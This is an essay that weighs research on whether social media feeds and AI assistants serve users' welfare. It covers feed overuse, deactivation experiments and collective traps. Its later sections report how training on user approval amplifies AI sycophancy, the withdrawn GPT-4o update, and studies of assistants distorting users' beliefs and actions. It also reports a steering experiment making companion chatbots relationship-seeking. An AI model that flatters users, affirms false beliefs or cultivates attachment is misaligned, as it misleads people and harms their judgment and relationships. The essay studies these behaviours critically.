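In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. In the same way, even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could make them worse off by assuming that they want whatever they consume.

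Their model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The impulsive self doesn't look ahead. With probability p, an item is so compelling that the user goes straight to the next one without deciding whether to stay. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

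items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the rest. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table gives the results for these values as the content becomes harder to stop viewing.

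| p | Items consumed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

When p is 0.9, the user would consume nearly three times as much as when p is 0, and would be worse off than if she had not opened the app. In the model she foresees this and stays away, so as p rises, her use grows steadily and then drops to zero. The paper compares this to people who use a platform heavily and then abruptly delete their accounts. A platform that adjusted p to get the longest sessions would set it at 5/6, just before she quits. At that point she consumes ten items and her benefit is exactly 0.

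The platform could not detect the problem from session length alone. If it had improved its content so that q rose to 0.9, and left p at 0, she would also consume ten items, but her benefit would be 10. Making content more compelling can also help her, because compelling items may be worth more. If v rises by 0.8 × p in the example, her benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls.

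Real users may stay past the point where the model predicts they would leave. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) found evidence that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. A user who thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 keeps coming back because she expects a benefit of 1 from each visit, but she actually gets −4.

Because W stands for what she would otherwise have done, a negative benefit is a harm on the comparative account. But this depends on the paper's treatment of the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Heathwood's example of someone whose severe upbringing left them averse to innocent pleasures is a reason for caution. That person's reflective self might score a pleasant evening of videos at −4, and a hedonist would say the reflective self is wrong.

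### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Researchers can test revealed preference by asking people about the posts a ranking selects for them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

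Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The political tweets in the engagement ranking were much angrier and made readers angrier too. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for politics, at least, people's use of the site didn't match their stated preferences.

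The researchers also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets according to that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want would therefore not satisfy someone who thinks it is good for people to understand those they disagree with.

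The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each feed only once. Participants were also asked about tweets one at a time, so the study could not detect overuse. A user might sincerely say that each tweet was good and still wish they had read half as many.

### Acting on a desire one would rather not have

Brown thinks that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people's wills are their own when they act on desires they endorse, unlike an addict who takes a drug he wishes he didn't want. Brown argues that current recommenders lead people away from their second-order desires "by design", because they rely on clicks and viewing time, which don't show whether people endorse what they are doing.

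The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If clicks don't reveal what people endorse, a designer who looks only at clicks can't tell when a feed is going wrong. But that doesn't show that feeds usually go wrong, and Milli's participants mildly approved, overall, of what the engagement ranking showed them. Brown also allows that feeds can help people find out what they want. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after noticing how many series with lesbian storylines Netflix recommended to her.

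We need evidence that people would like to use feeds less before we can say they use them against their own wishes. Someone might keep using a feed that leaves them worse off by their own standards for at least three reasons. They may lack the self-control to stop, they may want to leave but fear missing out while everyone else stays, or they may be misinformed about how the feed affects them. None of these explanations requires an objective list of what is good for people, because in each case we can point to something the person wants, or would want if they knew the facts.

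The best evidence about self-control comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise in *Digital addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Of these participants, 89% used the feature without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were happy with how much they used their phones.

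The researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Combining both results in an economic model, the researchers estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day to the use of 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes to that of 13%.

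This is good evidence of overuse, but weaker evidence that people would be better off without social media. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and point out that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. In Kleinberg's model, the user who wanted five items but consumes nine still has a net gain of 1.

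The researchers also helped participants choose their limits, so adding the feature to a phone would probably have a smaller effect. They ran the experiment early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common.

### Paying people to leave

If people overestimate what social media does for them, a period without it might correct the mistake. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and put a lower price on access to it.

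The lower price could mean that they had been poorly informed, expecting to miss Facebook and then finding that they didn't. It could also mean that their habit had weakened, or that they had adapted to doing without Facebook, as the fox did to doing without grapes. Elster faced the same problem with the farm worker who came to prefer the city, and suggested sending him back. The people in this experiment got their accounts back, and their use stayed low. This is some evidence that they hadn't merely adapted to being without Facebook, but a weakened habit would also have kept their use low.

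A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

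Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

Earlier experiments were smaller and their results varied more. Allcott and colleagues found seven in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with a weighted average improvement of 0.11. The smallest improvement was 0.02, among 151 people who gave up Facebook for a week, and was not distinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.47, among 140 people who gave up social media for a week.

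### Whether small effects mean little harm

*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the larger experiment, raises the question of how big the effect is. Leaving Facebook would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. If Facebook were making most of its users miserable, five extra weeks away should have helped them more than this.

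Some people could still be suffering serious harm even though the average gain is small. The average gain would be 0.06 if one user in ten gained 0.6 and nobody else changed. The researchers found a larger gain, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. But they had not planned that comparison in advance, and even 0.111 is a modest effect.

The baseline matters more. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. People who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps. In Joan's case, this is closer to comparing her app with a duller app than with the novel and the phone call. A small difference between two apps doesn't rule out a large difference between either of them and an evening with a friend.

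Participants also left while nearly everyone else stayed. An earlier study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin partly avoids this problem by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, when it reached whole campuses at once. They found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is larger than 0.060 but still small, though Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

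These results are good evidence that a few weeks away has no large average effect on mood, at least for the kind of people who volunteer. Fewer than 1% of those Meta invited completed the study. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people are getting what they want, since someone can be in a good mood and still wish she had spent the year differently.

### When everyone else stays

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that their answers could determine whether they were paid to leave. The table gives the average amounts for current users, taken from a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

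| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The students valued their own access to TikTok, but would also have paid to remove it from the whole campus. These answers are consistent because they use different baselines. If we give a campus without TikTok a value of $0, the average user on a campus with TikTok is at −$24. If she alone leaves, she loses another $55 and falls to −$79. She is therefore better off staying than leaving alone, but worse off than if nobody had TikTok. The paper calls this a product market trap.

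A desire account easily explains the harm, because each student gets what she wants most among her options but would prefer one that she can't bring about alone. Among users who wished their whole network would leave, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of participants wanted to live in a world without Maps, a non-social app included for comparison.

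The result also weakens a common argument that social media benefits people. Economists have estimated that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. Standard estimates of this kind hold other people's use fixed, so they would include the $55 as a benefit and leave out the $24.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average was only $6 and 46% of users put a negative value on the platform. The TikTok evidence isn't entirely consistent, though. By the payment measure, 60% of its users would rather their campus did without it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The students were also predicting what a campus without TikTok would be like, and they could be wrong, just as people may be wrong about how much they would miss Facebook.

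### When people's standards have shifted

People who set limits on their phones still want to use them less, and students who would pay to remove TikTok still want it gone, so their preferences have not fully adapted. Suppose instead that Joan used to think a good week included seeing her friends. Over several years her friends go out less, partly because they are on their phones too, and she stops expecting invitations. She comes to think a quiet evening with the app is all anyone needs. Her preference has adapted to a limited set of options. If her friends had kept inviting her and the app had given her a craving, she would be more like Parfit's addict.

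In most of these experiments, Joan would look like a satisfied user. She wouldn't set a limit or pay to keep one, and she would say she wanted more posts like the ones she saw. In the survey for the digital addiction experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Some were presumably using their phones sensibly, but others may have been like Joan, and the two groups can't be distinguished from the survey answers.

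The same problem affects the prices that students put on TikTok. They would pay $24 for a campus without it because they can still imagine that campus and like the idea. If later students lost interest in that alternative, the amount would fall to zero even if their lives were no better, and the fall would be misleading evidence that the trap had gone.

Deactivation experiments have a better chance of detecting adaptation, because Joan doesn't have to want to leave, only to accept being paid to. If she then feels happier, she was missing something she hadn't noticed while she was content, and even a hedonist can say so. But a few weeks may be too short for her to change her mind about what makes a good week, and her friends would still be on their phones. She would also judge how often she felt happy by her own standards, as the Calcutta widows judged their health, and those standards may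 have fallen. To detect a change in standards, researchers would need to ask people over several years what they think makes a good week, and check whether their answers change when whole groups of friends leave together.

*Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* observes that recommenders shape people's preferences as well as responding to them. This may be a reason to judge feeds by some standard other than what users want. But Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, who wrote the paper, doubt that anyone could build a recommender around a theory of the good life, because philosophers have not settled what a good life is.

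An objective-list theorist could at least judge Joan's evenings without waiting for her to change her mind, but might reach a mixed verdict. In the 2020 study by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, but they also watched more television alone and knew less about the news.

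## Assistants trained on user approval

Companies that make chatbots can ask users what they like, while companies that run feeds have to guess from clicks. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers also have people compare answers side by side. A thumbs-up is deliberate approval, so it looks like better evidence than a click. But people usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the rating mostly reflects how satisfied they feel at that moment.

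### How approval becomes a training signal

Suppose Joan promised to help her brother move house and cancelled on the morning of the move. He is upset, and she asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong. The assistant could flatter her by saying she was right to look after herself, or say candidly that she let him down and should apologise.

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach an assistant which kind of answer to give. They first have people read pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer in each pair. They then train a second model, the preference model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, they train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

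In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the chance that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. If people pick the flattering answer 62% of the time, the preference model fits their choices best when the gap between the scores is

rA − rB = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49

The reward gap between the flattering and candid answers depends on how often people prefer the flattering one, not on how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 62 people in 100 find the flattering answer slightly nicer, and the other 38 would lose a friend by following it. The gap is still 0.49. A desire account gives stronger desires more weight, so it could favour the candid answer even though most people preferred the flattering one.

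Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Sycophancy means that a model agrees with or praises its user without justification. In their analysis, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. The table applies this to Joan's two answers, using invented starting probabilities.

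| β | Assistant that starts by flattering 30% of the time | Assistant that starts by flattering 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 4 | 75% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 57% |

When people prefer flattery 62% of the time, the strongest training produces an assistant that flatters 98% of the time. Training has less flattery to amplify if the model is already confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks, as the second column illustrates. If people preferred correction, the same process would make the assistant more candid.

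People seem to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier study of existing comparison data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues also found in their own experiments that preference models often score agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

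On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

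Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release liked it, and the company followed the users' judgment. User approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so testing with users was likely to miss a fault that training had introduced.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

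Newer models may do this less. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that targeted training halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between two versions of the model released in 2026. According to company figures that Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance.

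Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the assistant to endorse what participants had done and another to disapprove. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

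In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in somebody else's dispute, and the effects on their judgment were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one.

These results are good evidence that the two kinds of answer lead people to different conclusions about a quarrel, but weaker evidence that flattery harms the person who receives it. The experiments measured what people intended to do and did not track how their relationships went afterwards. The harm from a missing apology may also fall mainly on the person who was owed one. And some relationships are not worth repairing, so being less willing to apologise can leave a person better off.

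Because the comparison was with an assistant that disapproved, some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They did not report whether it made people less willing to apologise, so both sets of results can be right.

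The evidence for dependence in Cheng's experiments is also thin, since it consists of people saying after one conversation that they would come back. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those in the assistant groups had twelve conversations each about personal problems. Users of the flattering assistant preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking the assistant, but by a smaller margin than users of the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. They felt better than users of the neutral assistant just after each conversation, but their broader emotional well-being was no different.

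### Signs of distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it over a week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant might lead a user astray. It might distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on them. It might also distort their value judgments, for example by declaring that a partner is "toxic" when the user has not worked out what they want from the relationship, or their actions, such as by writing a break-up message that doesn't express what the user really feels.

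The researchers judge each case by the user's own values, by which they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. They do not judge users by a list of goods because they think an assistant that substitutes its values for the user's takes something away from the user, even when the substitution is well meant.

A conversation transcript rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows more about the illness. The patient is exposed to bad influence but may be getting excellent care.

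The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorting beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. These rates are rough because the classifier could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels.

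The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgments in none. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

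| What was distorted | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, and they kept giving high ratings.

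The results suggest that ratings fall when people notice a problem, whether it is in their beliefs or their actions. The last column therefore doesn't show that ratings are reliable about actions and unreliable only about beliefs. The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Someone who sent an equally unsuitable message but never saw anything wrong with it would probably not appear in that row.

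The above-average approval in the middle column is also ambiguous. Users may like being misled, or many of these conversations may have helped them. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

User approval also does not necessarily carry over directly into the assistant's behaviour. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 questions that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment, and used the preference model to pick the best. This did not make answers that did so much more or less common. The result is better than we might expect from the table of Joan's two answers, but it also means that the preference model did little to discourage such answers.

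Showing that distortion occurred does not show that it caused harm, because a false belief might make someone happier. Someone with accurate beliefs who acts on their own values can also have a miserable life, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly treat distortion and harm as separate questions. Their standard also has trouble with values that have adapted. If Hawkins's housewife asked an assistant to help her become more obedient, and it gave her accurate and effective advice, she would be acting on her own values with true beliefs, so by this standard nothing would have gone wrong.

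### Following advice without lasting benefit

If assistants' advice mostly improved people's lives, we might see it in their well-being afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about their hobbies, and 59.5% reported following it. More than 60% of people followed even the highest-stakes advice.

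Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

The study didn't include a group who talked to nobody, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful answers, and career advice may take longer than three weeks to help. The study does show that people act on an assistant's advice readily enough for its quality to matter, and that their readiness to act on it is poor evidence that it does them good.

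### The user who never finds out

If Joan gets the flattering answer, she feels better, gives it a thumbs-up and doesn't apologise. Her brother stops calling, and she decides that he was always rather cold. She never learns that after the candid answer she would have had a bad evening, apologised, and been on good terms with him again within a week.

A hedonist can say that the flattery harmed her. Suppose the flattering answer gives her 3 units of pleasure and the candid one −2, while her brother's company over the next year would give her 4 if they drift apart and 12 if they make up. Then she gets 7 with flattery and 10 with candor. Not knowing what she is missing spares her the pain of finding out, but she is still worse off, because the hedonist compares the pleasure in the two possible years, not what she thinks of the year she gets.

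On a desire account, we need to know what she wanted when she asked. Perhaps she wanted to feel better (strength 3), to know whether she had been unfair (strength 4), and to stay close to her brother (strength 6). If we add the strengths of her satisfied desires and subtract those of her frustrated ones, she scores 3 − 4 − 6 = −7 with the flattering answer and −3 + 4 + 6 = 7 with the candid one. Once the flattering answer has led her to decide that her brother is cold, she may stop wanting to be close to him, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes. Her score then rises to −1 because the 6 no longer counts against her, but she is still worse off than she would have been with the candid answer.

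An objective-list theorist would say that she lost much of her relationship with her brother and some understanding of herself, and gained a pleasant evening. So the flattery harmed her on all three accounts, provided that the candid answer would have led to a reconciliation.

Suppose Colin writes poems and shows them only to an assistant, which tells him they are superb. They aren't, but he is delighted and never finds out. A hedonist would say that the flattery benefited him, unless criticism would have led to greater pleasure later.

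A desire theorist might reply that Colin wants to write good poems and isn't doing so, like the person on the experience machine who only seems to be writing a great novel. But those poems would have been just as bad without the flattery. On a desire account, the flattery harms him only if he wanted an honest opinion more than he wanted praise, or if criticism would have helped him write better poems. If we also ignore frustrated desires that a person doesn't know about, it harms him only if criticism would have improved his poems and he would have noticed the improvement.

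An objective list could include knowledge and achievement, so Colin's false opinion of his poems may count against him however he feels about it. On the mixed view that Parfit suggests, it would count against him much less if he doesn't care whether the poems are good. And if the list includes pleasure, his delight could outweigh the loss.

Most of the worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues found seem closer to Joan's than to Colin's. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people were thinking, and the rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. False beliefs of that kind are likely to have consequences, so we can often explain why they are bad for a person without deciding whether a false belief is bad in itself. But we have to find out what the consequences were, and we can't learn that from a thumbs-up, because Joan's and Colin's look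 the same.

The comparison so far has been with a candid assistant, but without any assistant Joan might have asked a friend, who might have flattered her too. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng similarly doubts that strangers on Reddit are a fair comparison, because people are often sycophantic in social life. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often expect an assistant to be neutral. That seems the right comparison for a regulator or a designer, but whether the assistant made Joan worse off depends on what would have happened without it. It did if she would have asked nobody and felt uneasy enough to phone her brother, but not if a friend would have told her the same thing.

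### Wanting reassurance and wanting to defer

One objection is that Joan and Colin got what they asked for. People reasonably want comfort, and Meng warns that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

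However, an assistant can comfort someone without giving a false verdict. Joan's assistant could tell her that anyone might have panicked that morning, that her brother is probably hurt because he relies on her, and that she should phone him. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the answer separately from whether it endorsed what the person had done. Endorsement changed people's judgments of the dispute, but warmth made no significant difference, so an assistant can apparently be kind to people without convincing them that they were right.

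The objection is strongest for people who know what they are getting. If Colin asks for encouragement because he writes better when he feels confident, and he takes the praise as encouragement, he isn't misled. But participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering assistant as "objective" or "fair", and flattery influenced people more when they thought its source was objective. The wording can also make flattery hard to recognise. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship. A person who takes such an answer for an outside opinion hasn't chosen reassurance over the truth, because they believe the reassuring answer is true.

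Wanting to defer is different from wanting praise. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their approval figures may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and do not treat deference as a problem in itself. Most people let doctors and mechanics make decisions for them and are better off for it. They usually defer because they want a good result, so a bad result frustrates the desire that led them to defer. Someone who asks an assistant to write a message to an ex-partner wants it to go well, and probably wants it to sound like them.

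But some people don't want to make certain decisions. If Joan is tired of planning meals and would rather eat a slightly worse dinner than think about it, a desire account implies that she is better off letting the assistant choose her meals. An objective-list theorist who values practical reason would hardly object to that, but might object if Joan let the assistant choose her friends.

People can also come to want to defer without deciding to. Some users in Sharma's study asked Claude what to do at every step and told it they couldn't think for themselves. Some may have been in a crisis and right to lean on whatever help they had. Others may have come to prefer handing over decisions because they had stopped believing they could make them, which would make the preference adaptive. Elster's suggestion for the fox was to lower the vine. The equivalent here would be to have the person make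 some small decisions alone for a few weeks, then ask whether they still wanted the assistant to make them.

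## AI companions and attachment without measured benefit

Some people want chatbots mainly for company. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and many people use general assistants in the same way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

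People can keep going back to something they enjoy less and less, and they can enjoy something that does nothing for the rest of their lives. So if someone talks to an AI companion every evening, we can't assume that they enjoy it or that it does them good.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, or getting pleasure from it, from wanting it, or feeling driven to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together because people learn to pursue what they enjoy, but with repetition people can keep wanting something they no longer like much. Someone who has smoked for twenty years may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still leave a warm restaurant to have one. People can also like something without wanting it, as when somebody enjoys every concert a friend takes them to but never thinks of buying a ticket.

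Hedonists measure well-being by how much people like what they get, while plain desire theorists measure it by whether people get what they want. If a product makes people like it less and want it more, its users are worse off by the hedonist standard but, as long as they can get it, better off by the desire standard, with Parfit's addict as the extreme case. A desire theorist who counts only desires for things that appeal to the person, as Heathwood suggests, would agree with the hedonist.

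Wanting something more while enjoying it less isn't always a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships too, while attachment deepens. That attachment makes sense because the two people get something else from each other, such as support. To find out whether people also get such a benefit from AI companions, we need to measure liking, wanting and benefit separately over time.

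### Five versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues did this in a four-week experiment with the same 2,028 adults. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. Using thousands of paired answers, one friendlier than the other, they found a pattern v in the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user. They could then add this pattern, called a steering vector, at any strength λ:

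steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × v

With λ = 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user's life. With λ = −1, it was cold and formal. Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. Requests for a different style barely changed the steered model in tests.

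The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five strengths, λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The main comparison is between warm versions of the model, with λ above 0, and cold ones, with λ below 0.

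The warm versions were not much warmer than ordinary products. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, the median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama with λ = 0.28.

### How liking and wanting changed

Participants rated the model after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 each time:

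11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4

People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. By the end they liked them less than before, but still slightly more than the alternative. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month.

Wanting increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this sadness separation distress and treat it as their main sign of wanting. It averaged 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It also grew over the month, faster with the warm versions, though most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. By the end, users of warm versions also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship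 in future, after adjustment for their initial answers.

Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the displays of feeling seem to have put some people off. A developer who adjusted warmth to increase return visits would therefore choose a level well below the maximum and not far above that of existing models.

The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. The 44% who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left. But people with the coldest version also said goodbye often, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

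People felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. If these attachments were maturing like a friendship, people should have felt better understood. Their health didn't improve either. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into scores for emotional and social health. Users of warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The first interval excludes even an effect as small as the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook.

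A hedonist could still find a small benefit, because pleasant minutes count for a hedonist even if they don't change questionnaire scores four weeks later. People felt about 2.5 points more positive right after a conversation with a warm version than with a cold one, although this advantage shrank over the month.

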